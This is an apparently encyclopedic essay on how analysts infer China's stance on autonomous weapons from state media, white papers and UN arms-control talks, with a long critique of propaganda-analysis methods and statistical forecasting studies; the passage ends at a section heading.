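# Inferring China's official position on autonomous weapons from state media, academic writing and UN statements

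## Who speaks for Beijing, and what counts as its position on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can find, choose and attack targets without a person directing each attack. China is adding AI to its armed forces, and its diplomats have taken part for years in UN talks on whether to restrict such weapons. Yet Beijing publishes little about how much its own systems may do unsupervised. Foreign governments, scholars and journalists therefore infer its policy from Party and military newspapers, articles by Chinese scholars and officers, government white papers, and what Chinese diplomats say, sign and vote for at the UN.

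The reticence is partly a matter of principle. White papers are formal policy documents issued in the name of the State Council, China's cabinet. The one that bears most directly on autonomous weapons is the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). On nuclear arms, the paper holds that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice, and it counts China's white papers, two on arms control and ten on national defence since 1995, as part of that openness. It treats military AI in much the same way, with four paragraphs of principles that do not name a Chinese weapon, a permitted degree of autonomy, or the rank of the officer who may approve a strike.

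The civilian government budget is no more revealing. It does not show detailed spending by individual military units, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), a profile from a worldwide survey of state-run media. Other governments compile their own accounts of China's military. The Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) is one of a series that the US Congress has required every year for 25 years.

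### The channels and whom they answer to

Most of what Chinese institutions publish on military affairs comes through the Party, the government or the armed forces. Xi Jinping is at the top of all three. He heads the Party, which directs the government, and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

The People's Daily is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translates Chinese policy writing and profiles the publications it comes from. Its *Original Source* entry on the People's Daily describes a mouthpiece that reports directly to the Central Committee's propaganda department and is the designated outlet for the Party's views and future policies. Qiushi ("Seeking Truth") is the Party's theoretical journal, in which ministers, provincial leaders and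 the top leadership explain the reasoning behind policy. The *Original Source* entry on Qiushi places it under the Central Party School and the Central Committee, and describes it as useful for early signs of where policy is heading. Every issue of Qiushi's English edition carries an article by Xi, according to China Daily (2025).

Xinhua, the state news agency, is on the government side. State Media Monitor (2026) lists it as a ministerial-rank institution directly under the State Council, though its president, Fu Hua, also sits on the Party's Central Committee and came to the job from a municipal propaganda department. Xinhua matters to outside readers mainly for its official releases, or *tonggao*, which count as the authoritative version of a political meeting or policy statement because the leadership approves them, according to Lingua Sinica's *Xinhua News Agency*. The foreign ministry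 addresses other states through its spokespeople, position papers and delegation in Geneva. The Information Office, which issues white papers, is a second name for the Party's propaganda department, known in English as the Central Publicity Department, according to State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026), so white papers are not the purely governmental documents they appear to be.

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. State Media Monitor places it inside the Commission's Political Work Department, which handles Party loyalty, ideology and personnel in the armed forces, and found no independent board or outside regulator over its editors. In a letter for the newspaper's seventieth anniversary, in December 2025, Xi told it to remember that it belongs to the Party and serves the military. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*,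 a study of its coverage of AI, Lim (2026) writes that nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional authorisation. Lim reasonably concludes that its coverage can show which positions the institution has repeatedly approved and declined to revise, but not what officers privately believe. After an investigation removed two senior generals in January 2026, the Commission had only two members left, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

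The defence ministry deals with foreign militaries and the public but does not command the forces. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025) reproduces the ministry's own statement that its website aims to spread China's defence policies to the outside world. The site also gathers news from the Commission's organs and from every service. The military media centre that includes PLA Daily also runs this website, so the same sentence in both places is a single statement. The People's Daily adds little independent confirmation either, since PLA Daily closely follows its line, according to the CSIS *Original Source* entry on the military paper.

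People at military academies and civilian universities also write under their own names. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main research institute, and the same CSIS entry summarises a piece in which an academy researcher listed the underdeveloped automation of Russia's weapons among its deficiencies in Ukraine. The piece is decent evidence that someone at the academy thinks automation useful, but weak evidence of what the Commission has decided. Analysts judge how much weight a byline adds using methods of ranking sources that they have developed over decades.

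Occasionally, a Chinese position becomes public through another government's account of talks with Beijing. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is an American official's paraphrase of a Chinese commitment, not a Chinese text.

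### One munition, in, on and out of the loop

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area, searches for a target with a camera or radar receiver, and dives into it. The same munition can operate under three degrees of human control.

With a human in the loop, the munition sends back an image of, say, an air-defence radar and attacks only if the operator approves. With a human on the loop, it picks out the radar and starts to attack by itself, while an operator watches and can call it off. With the human out of the loop, a crew launches it towards an area to hit any radar of a certain type, and after that nobody sees the choice of target or can stop the attack.

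These three munitions look identical from the outside. The difference may lie in a software setting, a standing order, or the state of the radio link. If an enemy jams the link, an operator who was in the loop no longer is, and the munition will either abort or carry on, depending on how its makers programmed it. Analysts can't see these differences in a parade photograph, which is a large part of why they rely so heavily on texts.

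The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body in which states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), has a working description of them. The version of 18 December 2025, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target with no operator intervening while it performs those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand, or if its users employ it only to destroy objects. The out-of-the-loop munition therefore qualifies, although its crew told it what kind of radar to look for, and the munition that waits for approval does not. The supervised munition is harder to place, because its operator could step in but need not, and the text leaves open the possible exclusion of certain types of system. The whole description is provisional, because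 the text opens with the understanding that no part has reached consensus until every part has. Since 2022 China has had its own category, "unacceptable autonomous weapons", for the systems it says states should prohibit.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states not to narrow the description of LAWS, because every later provision depends on it.

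Under the GGE on LAWS draft, a munition could choose which radar to attack with nobody watching and still count as being under human control. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. States can restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and they can fit the weapon with a means of deactivating it or a self-destruct mechanism. A crew can do most of this before launch.

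### Three senses of "position"

China's declared position is what it tells other states, its doctrinal position is what its military teaches its officers, and its operational position is what its forces build and what their orders permit them to do. Because "human control" is such a broad term, these positions can differ without anyone having said anything false.

Suppose a Chinese brigade fields the munition described above. In Geneva, a diplomat repeats the line from the 2025 white paper that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". This is true in the sense that an officer chose the search area, the type of target and the time limit. In a PLA classroom, an instructor teaches that AI assists while the commander decides and bears the responsibility. Lim found that formula repeatedly in PLA Daily between 2018 and 2026, along with the idea that commanders may delegate bounded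 autonomy if they keep the authority to intervene. The instructor's formula is also true of the brigade, since the commander decided to launch and could recall the munition while the link held. But the brigade's orders allow the munition to finish its attack if jamming cuts the link. An outsider who took the diplomat's true statement as a promise that a person approves every strike would therefore be wrong. The formula that Bessent reported, with humans "involved" in decisions, would also allow such orders.

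The channels match the three senses only roughly. White papers, the foreign ministry and the defence ministry's website address outside audiences, so they are the natural place to look for the declared position. PLA Daily is aimed at the military itself. State Media Monitor notes that military rules call for subscriptions down to squad level, so the paper's readers include ordinary soldiers, which makes it a better guide to what the PLA teaches. It is still only indirect evidence, because the PLA keeps its combat regulations internal.

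China does not publish its operational position through any channel. Outsiders infer it from weapons on display, exports, tenders and exercises, which provide more evidence of what a system can do than of what a unit is permitted to do with it. The declared position does contain one clue, which is lost when only its promise of human control is quoted. After making that promise, China's State Council Information Office adds that China "advances its military intelligence" in line with global military trends and its own defence needs. "Military intelligence" here means AI in the armed forces, not espionage.

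### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Much of the declared position took shape around one treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through five separate protocols. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and the GGE has led the discussions since 2017, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations, open to all parties. It makes no law, but drafts a report, and the parties decide what to do with it. The parties also set its mandate and its calendar, which in 2026 came to ten days, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The CCW has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any single state can block one, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks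 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

The events of 2026 show how the rule works in practice. In September the GGE adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Reaching consensus required a text that campaigners called significantly watered down in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the parties met for a review conference, and a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. First "protocol" became "an instrument". By half past three on the last night, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for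 a treaty, and is plainly disappointed, but the account of the drafts is specific, and the Associated Press reports the same outcome, two more years of talks.

Consensus decisions make China's position hard to infer, because a government that dislikes a text can stay quiet while another blocks it, and one that likes the text never has to prove it. In Løvold's account, Russia and the United States did the blocking, and China does not appear. China did not block the final wording, or there would have been no agreement, but an analyst can conclude from this only that Beijing could tolerate it. An analyst cannot tell from the November result whether Chinese diplomats would have accepted the word "negotiate".

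### What a correct inference has to get right

An inference about China's position may concern its content, its timing, or a particular act such as the next vote or signature. Getting one of these right is weak evidence of being able to get the others right.

Content means the substance of the policy. For the loitering munition, an analyst would have to say whether Beijing would ban the out-of-the-loop version, keep it under conditions, or reserve the right to build it while calling for limits. Later Chinese documents will confirm or refute a claim about the declared position. The operational position may stay secret for decades, during which nobody could check a claim about it.

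Predicting when new rules will come is a harder test, and one that is easy to avoid. Someone who sees PLA Daily print more and more about autonomous systems may conclude that new rules are on the way, but unless they give a date, that forecast can't be proven wrong.

Votes and signatures are the clearest events to check a forecast against. The UN General Assembly records how each country voted, and a declaration lists the states that signed it. The CCW offers much less to check because it decides by consensus and so has no tally. Even with clear events, a forecaster needs a base rate, meaning how often the event happens regardless of any signal. If China had signed two of the last ten declarations on military AI (the numbers are invented), someone who always predicted that it would not sign would be right eight times out of ten without reading a Chinese newspaper. A careful reader of the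 People's Daily who also got eight right would have done no better. Even ten out of ten would be limited evidence of skill, because a forecaster with an 80 per cent chance of being right each time would get all ten right about one time in nine.

An analyst can also predict a vote correctly but misread the position behind it. Suppose the analyst expects China to abstain on a resolution because it wants to remain free to build weapons. China does abstain, but because it objects to moving the talks out of the CCW. The analyst will probably misjudge the next text that comes up inside the CCW, where that objection doesn't apply.

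## Ranking sources and wording in past crises

Analysts first learned to weigh Chinese bylines by studying Beijing's threats to other states. They rank whoever issued a warning, note the exact phrase, look up when Beijing last used it, and watch whether the next warning comes from someone more senior. The approach is older than the People's Republic. In 1941 the US government began analysing foreign broadcasts in an office that became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS). According to *Research on Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an FBIS memo on its own history, the rule that analysts must sort commentary by level of authority came from Hans Speier, who headed the German section during the war.

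Harold Graves, who organised the office, explained its reasoning to Congress in 1944 with the example of a boy who has been in a fight. If the boy is asked who won and replies that the other one didn't fight fair, any parent knows that he lost. Graves argued that a run of atrocity stories on German radio could likewise mean that the war was going badly for Germany. This kind of inference requires knowing how the speaker usually behaves, so FBIS kept files of communist leaders' statements, some of which went back 40 years.

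The memo offers two reasons why a government often fails to hide its intentions in the press, even when it knows foreigners are reading. Leaders use the press to tell lower officials the official line, and people tend to keep their words consistent with what they do. Both reasons are plausible, but an analyst can't use either to estimate how often a given phrase comes before a given act.

### From the byline to the phrase

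*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, gives the fullest ranking of Chinese sources. It arranges them in three parallel columns, each ordered from most to least authoritative.

| Leaders | Official protests | People's Daily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
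| Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Foreign ministry spokesman's statement | "Observer" article |
| Provincial Party chief or governor | Remark at a foreign ministry briefing | Other bylines with some extra weight |

The table leaves out most of what the People's Daily prints. An editorial or commentator article expresses the position of the newspaper, and through it the Central Committee, while a professor's signed article in the same issue expresses only the professor's view. Godwin and Miller rank PLA Daily's editorials and commentator articles at least one level lower and normally leave them out when they track warnings. A leader's remarks count in full once Chinese media have published them. Godwin and Miller advise caution when only foreign media report the remarks, because Beijing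 has not checked the translation. Bessent's second-hand account of the Shenzhen agreement ranks lower still.

Pen names are harder to rank. The People's Daily publishes comment on foreign affairs under the name "Zhong Sheng", a pun on "voice of China". In *More Method than Madness*, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2025) calls this byline the newspaper's most authoritative voice and says it probably represents the top leadership. Godwin and Miller's table has no row for it. The nearest fit is the bottom row, for bylines that matter more than ordinary comment but do not clearly commit the whole newspaper, so a Zhong Sheng piece would rank below an editorial. The table also goes out of date as bylines change. The "editorial department article", once the highest form, has disappeared, and the "observer" byline vanished after the 1960s and returned for one crisis in 1999.

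Godwin and Miller list nine Chinese warnings in roughly ascending order of threat. At the bottom, Beijing tells its opponent that it is "playing with fire". Further up, it says that its restraint is not weakness, that it "cannot stand idly by" and that its forbearance "has limits". Near the top, it says the opponent will meet "the punishment it deserves" and should not "complain later" of having had no clear warning. Many of these phrases also appear in minor commentary, where they mean much less, and Godwin and Miller insist that the rank of the source matters more than the phrase.

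The analyst then checks how China used similar wording in the past. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft in Chinese airspace. China had not retaliated after any of the previous 495, which went back to 1958, so analysts could safely discount the new one. In December 1978, FBIS staff found that Beijing's warnings to Vietnam contained threats it had not used since 1962, when it attacked India. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later. Godwin and Miller's chronologies show how close the wording was. On 22 September 1962 a People's Daily editorial told New Delhi that it could not claim to have had no warning, and on 25 December 1978 the newspaper told Hanoi almost the same thing. According to the memo, it would not have been rash to expect an attack, but the memo dates from ten years later and cites no forecast that FBIS issued at the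 time.

### How long the warnings lasted

The Vietnamese case is the clearest example of warnings rising in rank and severity. In July 1978 officials in China's border provinces protested about incidents on the frontier. Vice foreign ministers took up the complaint in August and September, and the People's Daily ran its first commentator article on the border on 4 September. By late October the foreign ministry was protesting in its own name. On 7 November it added that Hanoi should not mistake China's restraint for weakness. Three days later the newspaper moved up to an editorial, in which it asked how far Vietnam would go. In its editorial of 25 December, it said Hanoi had "gone far enough". Godwin and Miller take this as the point at which Beijing had decided to use force. China attacked on 17 February 1979, nearly seven months after the first local protests and 54 days after that editorial.

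China's dispute with India took longer to lead to war. Godwin and Miller's chronology begins with a protest in August 1961, fourteen months before China attacked on 20 October 1962. Beijing warned India not to mistake its restraint for weakness almost a year before attacking, but gave Vietnam the equivalent warning only about fifteen weeks ahead. The sharpest editorial to India came 28 days before the fighting. An analyst who applied that interval to Vietnam would have expected an attack in late January 1979, nearly four weeks too early. China also proposed talks to India in August, September and early October 1962, so a friendlier message between two threats did not mean that the danger had passed.

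India and Vietnam are the only wars for which the study gives a full chronology. Godwin and Miller describe the warnings before China entered the Korean War in 1950 as a rudimentary version of the same practice. Those warnings failed in a more basic way, because Washington did not recognise them. In the essay *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2021), Carter, a US Air Force officer, argues that this failure greatly lengthened the war and raised its cost.

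Other cases fit this pattern badly. On 2 March 1969 some 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. Godwin and Miller count the Sino-Soviet dispute among the crises in which Beijing escalated its warnings, but they concede that the clashes may be the one time it risked a major war without first warning its opponent. In January 1974 Beijing threatened force unless South Vietnam withdrew its troops from the Spratly Islands. Within weeks it had seized the rest of a different group, the Paracels, from South Vietnam, which was weak and isolated. Godwin and Miller regard this as the only case in which China may have preferred surprise to deterrence.

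Some Chinese signals never appear in print. Carter writes, citing the China scholar Allen Whiting, that in May 1962 Beijing moved troops to the Taiwan Strait without publicity and relied on American and Taiwanese intelligence to notice. Carter argues that a private threat lets the other side back down without losing face. During the 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal, Beijing restricted imports of Philippine bananas, saying that inspectors had found pests. A newspaper reader would have missed the first signal and could easily have taken the second for an ordinary plant-health measure.

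### What a missing commentary means

Analysts also read omissions, such as a foreign slight that the People's Daily ignores or a leader it does not criticise. After President Trump added a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods on 1 February 2025, China replied with moderate tariffs, blacklisted two American companies and imposed export controls on five metals. Pei found that the People's Daily gave the dispute muted coverage in February and March and ran no commentaries by Zhong Sheng. He takes this as a sign that Chinese leaders did not want to overreact or close off a compromise.

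On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a further 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. China matched it two days later and restricted exports of seven rare earths. Between 5 April and 13 May the People's Daily ran fourteen Zhong Sheng commentaries, about one every three days. The commentaries blamed Washington and stressed the harm the trade war would do until 7 May, when the two governments announced talks in Geneva. After that they emphasised the benefits of dialogue.

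Pei's account of the early silence is reasonable, but Pei wrote it knowing what happened next. Someone reading the same pages at the end of March could have concluded correctly that Beijing wanted to avoid escalation, and incorrectly that it would continue to hold back. The silence reflected Beijing's preference at the time, but its next move depended on what Washington did. The silence was also confined to the newspaper, since the export controls had been in force since February. Pei finds it hard to recall another period with so many of these commentaries but doesn't say how many appear in a normal month, so two months with none could reflect a decision or just a quiet spell.

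The evidence is stronger for the other omission Pei identifies. Official media blamed the US government throughout the dispute but never attacked Trump personally, even though almost everything else about the coverage changed over those months. That consistency suggests they were instructed not to. Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, which fits with Beijing protecting direct contact between the two leaders.

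The tone of commentaries under one byline can change within a day, so an analyst who reads only one may misjudge Beijing's mood, however highly they rank the author. On 8 July 2025 the People's Daily used the Zhong Sheng name to threaten retaliation if Trump restored his tariffs, and to threaten countries that made deals with Washington at China's expense (Carroll, 2025, *China warns Trump on tariff plans and targets supply chain alliances*, Quartz). By Pei's account, a commentary under the same name on 9 July called for a new generation of envoys for Sino-American friendship.

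### Six questions about a threat to Australia

Social media has made it easier to mistake prominent voices for official ones. In May 2021 Hu Xijin, editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, wrote on Twitter that if Australian troops fought the PLA in the Taiwan Strait, Chinese missiles would very probably strike bases in Australia. In *The Signal and the Noise* (The Diplomat, 2021), Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used the threat to demonstrate a new RAND framework. The framework has five factors: the strategic context, the signal's content, its intended audience, its source's authority, and its scope, meaning how widely other official voices repeat it. RAND also condensed the framework into six questions for busy policymakers.

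| Question | Answer for Hu's threat |
| --- | --- |
| Has the foreign or defence ministry, or anyone higher, criticised the foreign action and warned against more? | No. A defence ministry spokesperson criticised Australia on 27 May but threatened nothing |
| Have trusted intermediaries, such as former officials, passed on the same message? | No |
| Has China applied several rounds of non-military pressure? | Partly. It had squeezed Australian trade since 2020, but over other disputes |
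| Has it moved forces closer to the area? | No |
| Has it held exercises nearby that rehearse the operation? | No |
| Has it tested weapons relevant to its likely war plan? | No |

Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that Hu's threat was extremely unlikely to be authoritative, because all five factors counted against it. Hu wrote in English, Chinese-language state media did not repeat the threat widely, and the Global Times does not represent the government's official views. Still, Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought that Hu's freedom to make the threat showed that talk of war with Australia had become acceptable in China.

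This is sound practice, and it corrects the mistake of treating all state media as one voice. But this was an easy case. Hu's threat applied only if Australian troops joined a war over Taiwan, so the absence of missile strikes doesn't show whether the answer was right. The article also doesn't report how often the six questions would have separated real threats from empty ones in the past. The first answer took some judgement too, since the spokesperson did criticise Australia and a less careful reader might have given half a point.

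### The one score from captured records

The method has a measured success rate, but for Nazi Germany rather than China. Alexander George analysed German propaganda for the US government during the war. His 1955 study, *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, examined the difficulty of predicting an opponent's next move. His book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) compared the inferences his wartime colleagues had drawn from German broadcasts with captured German records, above all the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. According to FBIS, 81 per cent of the inferences proved accurate.

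In George's reconstruction, the analysts started with the content of a broadcast and asked what propaganda goal would explain it, then what the leaders must have known, expected or intended in order to have that goal. In the best example, German propagandists were promising their public retaliation for Allied bombing. British analysts reasoned that Goebbels would not deceive Germans about a coming increase in their country's power, so some new weapon must exist. They also judged that he would not raise hopes more than three months ahead, which let them estimate when the Germans expected to be ready. The weapon turned out to be the V-1 flying bomb.

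CIA's *Propaganda Analysis*, a review of George's book from the agency's files, names this case and one other as cases where the American analysts did worse than the British. The other was North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. Nobody had told the Americans to look for German worries about that region, so they kept searching the broadcasts for German views of an Allied landing in northern Europe. The review also reports George's warning that a government planning a surprise may skip the propaganda that would normally prepare its public, which seriously limits the use of propaganda analysis for foreseeing an attack.

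The 81 per cent figure covers only inferences that George could score against the records, and the analysts chose which inferences to write down. It also combines claims about the German leaders' mood and circumstances with forecasts of what they would do, and the former may well be easier to get right. There is no base rate for comparison, so nobody can say how well an informed guess would have done without the broadcasts. According to the CIA review, George cautiously concluded that propaganda analysis could be an objective diagnostic tool for certain kinds of inference and that its techniques could improve.

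Even if the figure is accurate, it does not apply to China. Goebbels directed an unusually disciplined press and left a diary against which analysts' inferences could be checked. Analysts of Beijing have no such record, so the best they can do is compare its warnings with publicly visible events, such as wars.

### Wars that were chosen because they happened

A historian who starts from wars and works backwards will find warnings before most of them, but cannot tell from this how often warnings lead to war. That requires starting from the warnings and counting those that were not followed by war. Social scientists call the mistake of working backwards from wars selecting on the outcome, and the resulting error can be large. Anyone who collected every "serious warning" about American aircraft from FBIS's files would have found 495 that China never acted on.

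Godwin and Miller avoid the worst form of this mistake because they include crises that ended without an attack. Besides Korea, India, the Soviet border and Vietnam in 1979, where China attacked, they find the same pattern of warnings during the American war in Vietnam in 1965–68 and over Taiwan in 1991, 1995, 1999 and 2003–04. By their account, Beijing stopped short of war in those five cases. With four attacks in nine episodes, a forecaster who always said "no attack" would have been right more often than one who believed every warning. Even this tally overstates the method's accuracy, because Godwin and Miller looked for major crises and left out hundreds of small protests.

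The count also depends on what one calls force. In 1965–68 Chinese anti-aircraft gunners fired at American planes over North Vietnam. After Taiwan's president visited the United States in 1995, China test-fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and held landing exercises. The missile tests and exercises would fit a prediction of "military action" but not a prediction of an attack.

The 1999 crisis is the hardest to reconcile with the ladder of warnings. In July, Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state". In August the People's Daily revived the "observer" byline, and between 7 and 16 September it ran six commentator articles. Generals promised to defend China's sovereignty, and a communist newspaper in Hong Kong reported an order to prepare for war. Godwin and Miller judge these the highest and clearest warnings of any crisis since the Cold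 War. The warnings stopped almost immediately after 16 September, by which time Taiwan's bid for a UN seat had failed and President Clinton had reassured Beijing.

Seven of the nine phrases on the list, the second to the eighth, match what Beijing and its newspapers told Vietnam between 7 November 1978 and 18 February 1979, in the same order. Much of the list is therefore a record of one crisis that ended in war. The eighth phrase, about being "driven beyond forbearance", ranks second-highest but gave Vietnam no warning, because it comes from the statement Beijing issued on the day it attacked and from an editorial the day after.

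Defenders have good answers to some of this. FBIS used the 495 empty warnings to argue that frequency separates noise from signal, so a phrase Beijing has not printed for sixteen years means far more than one it repeats every few days. The method is right, but the evidence is thin, because the phrase about having given clear warning came before just two wars, in 1962 and 1979. Even if such a phrase led to war only half the time, there would be a one in four chance of war following both times.

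The second answer is that Beijing issues warnings to avoid fighting. If Taiwan's leaders retreat and China does not attack, the warning has worked and is not a false alarm. Godwin and Miller take this view of 1965–68 and 1991, and argue that in every Taiwan crisis Washington reassured Beijing and Taipei eventually backed down. This may well be true, but the theory is hard to refute because it can explain an attack as proof that the warning was serious and the absence of one as proof that it worked. To test it, an analyst would have to write down beforehand what the other side must do to satisfy Beijing, then see whether China attacked when the other side did not do it.

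The most defensible claim is the narrower one that China seldom starts a major fight without warning. If that is true, a lack of high-level warnings is reassuring. The 1969 ambush and the seizure of the Paracels are evidence against the claim, though neither was a full-scale war, and Godwin and Miller themselves think surprise is most likely where China could win quickly against an isolated opponent. Researchers can also test the claim statistically by counting People's Daily articles over many years instead of studying chosen crises.

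### From threats to arms-control policy

The ladder fits a border crisis better than a policy on autonomous weapons. A threat has a target, a demand and usually a trigger, and Beijing raises the pressure until the other side yields or fighting starts. When China tells other states which weapons it would prohibit, it is not threatening anyone, and its position may stand for years. An analyst who waits for warnings to move from a spokesman's remarks to an editorial will probably see nothing, even if the policy is changing. Half of RAND's six questions concern troops, exercises and weapons tests, which have no obvious counterpart in a treaty negotiation.

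Inferences about China's position on autonomous weapons are also harder to check than predictions about a crisis. China's attack on Vietnam was public knowledge the day it began, 17 February 1979, so analysts who interpret crisis signals can at least learn from their mistakes. A change in China's operational position might never become public.

The ranking of sources is one part of the method that does carry over, provided that the analyst adapts it to the question. Godwin and Miller leave PLA Daily out of their ranking because they want to know when the leadership is threatening another state. Someone who wants to know what officers learn about human control should rank it near the top. A high rank also doesn't make a source precise. The 2025 white paper's assurance of human control has the government's full authority but is still vague.

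The second is comparing wording over time. Constant repetition makes a warning less meaningful in a crisis, but in policy it is evidence that the line still holds, as Lim assumes in reading PLA Daily. The useful signal is then a change in a formal text, and the Taiwan record contains a good example. Beijing had long named two conditions that might lead it to use force: a declaration of independence by Taipei, or foreign intervention to promote one. In February 2000 it published a white paper that added a third, Taipei's indefinite refusal to negotiate unification. Nearly four years later, a Chinese official in New York cited the third condition as existing policy. Someone who compared the white paper with earlier statements could have spotted the change on the day it came out, without any ladder of threats, and recognised it when officials repeated it.

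## Statistical tests of whether the People's Daily predicts action

The crises Godwin and Miller studied can't show how often strong words are not followed by action. Researchers can measure this by scoring the People's Daily every day or every quarter, including quiet periods, and checking what China did next. Two projects have done this on a large scale. One measures threats against Taiwan, and the other tries to detect changes in domestic policy before they happen.

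### Threats to Taiwan, day by day

Political scientists disagree about what an autocracy's threats mean. The hands-tying theory holds that leaders tend to carry out public threats because backing down would lose them face at home. According to the bluster theory, leaders make vague threats instead of acting. Survey experiments suggest that people in autocracies like tough talk even when no military action follows, so a leader can use it to cover for inaction. Wong (2026), in *Forecasting the use of force*, tested the two theories against each other using China's behaviour towards Taiwan from 2016 to 2022.

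To measure threats, Wong built a list of phrases from more than two million People's Daily articles published from 1949 to 2023. A classifier first removed articles unrelated to foreign affairs. The search began with three terms, "consequences", "all consequences" and "serious consequences", taken from an earlier survey experiment in which a Chinese leader warned that Japan would bear responsibility for the consequences if it kept its structures on disputed territory. To find related terms, Wong used Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. The terms closest to these three under each of the five Chinese leaderships since 1949 came to 1,160 candidates, excluding duplicates.

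With two research assistants, Wong cut these to 19. A phrase qualified only if it conveyed bad consequences without naming an action or a date. "Respond with force" was too explicit, and "not tolerate" expressed only a negative attitude. An article's score is the number of these phrases per 100 words. Among the 1,111 political articles with Taiwan in the title, the highest score was 2.06.

The record of what China did comes from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a database that automatically turns news reports into daily entries on what one state did to another. Its scale of hostility runs down to −10, the category "fight", which includes the use of force. Wong counted a day as an escalation if the database had a −10 event with China as the actor and Taiwan as the target. Verbal threats rate −6 and embargoes −8, so neither counted. The model is a logistic regression, which estimates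 the odds of an escalation on a given day:

ln(odds of escalation on day t) = β₀ + β₁·T(t−1) + … + β_d·T(t−d) + α(year)

T is the average threat score of the day's articles, the β terms are the weights of the scores one to d days earlier, and α allows the general level of tension to differ by year. In the simplest version, which uses only the previous day's score, a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of escalation by 2.7. The result held when Wong added the same day's score, the scores of the four days before, and whether China had escalated the day before. It also held with three-day and five-day averages, a different scoring method, and a regression designed for rare events.

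This is good evidence that China's threats are not pure bluster. It is weaker evidence that the People's Daily helps forecast escalation, because the threat and the escalation may both be reactions to the same event. If a senior American politician lands in Taipei, the newspaper will probably threaten consequences and the air force will probably fly sorties, and anyone who saw news of the visit could have predicted both. The model has no variable for visits, elections or arms sales, so it can't show how much the newspaper adds to ordinary news.

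The 1,111 articles left at least 1,446 of the 2,557 days without one, and Wong gave those days a threat score of zero. Part of the effect may therefore come from whether the newspaper was writing about Taiwan at all. Versions of the averaged model that left out the zeros gave consistent results, which partly answers this concern. "Escalation" here also means something short of war, since China and Taiwan did not go to war in these years. The "fights" in the database were lesser events, and a program that sorts news reports will sometimes sort them wrongly.

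Despite the article's title, its regressions use all seven years of data. Wong doesn't report a test on days outside the data used to fit the model, the share of escalations the model caught or its rate of false alarms. The model fits the data from 2016 to 2022, but we don't know how well it would have forecast 2022 if someone had used it in 2021. The phrase list also draws on text from the whole period, though this probably matters little, because the researchers chose phrases for their meaning and not for how well they matched escalations. The replication files are public, so another researcher could fit the model to the first five years and test it on the last two.

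### The draft that came before

Four years earlier, *Don't Say I Have Not Warned You* (Wong, 2022), a conference draft marked "extremely preliminary", tried a broader version of the idea on more than 10,000 People's Daily articles about 22 foreign crises and disputes between 1949 and 2020. Wong's theory was also different. She argued that escalation is risky, so Beijing first has to justify it to audiences at home and abroad by inflating what is at stake. The word list therefore measured how vital the newspaper made a dispute sound, which Wong calls issue salience. The scores differed systematically between disputes that China later escalated and those it calmed, both 30 and 10 days beforehand.

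For example, in 2014 the People's Daily described the dispute with Vietnam in the South China Sea as mere "friction", and diplomacy followed. In 2016 it described the dispute there with the Philippines as an "invasion", and China immediately held military exercises.

The two papers share an author, a newspaper and a technique, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The 2026 article makes a narrower claim that others can check more easily, since it deals with one dispute and takes its outcomes from an existing database. The draft concludes that, if its theory is right, China will never use force pre-emptively. China's ambush of a Soviet patrol in 1969 is hard to reconcile with that claim. In the 2026 article, Wong says only that official rhetoric is a reliable indicator of China's short-term intentions towards Taiwan. The draft also provides little evidence about periods without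 a dispute, because all its cases were already disputes. It might help an analyst judge how a dispute will develop, but it can't show how often the newspaper makes an issue sound vital and no action follows.

### What a signal is worth when changes are rare

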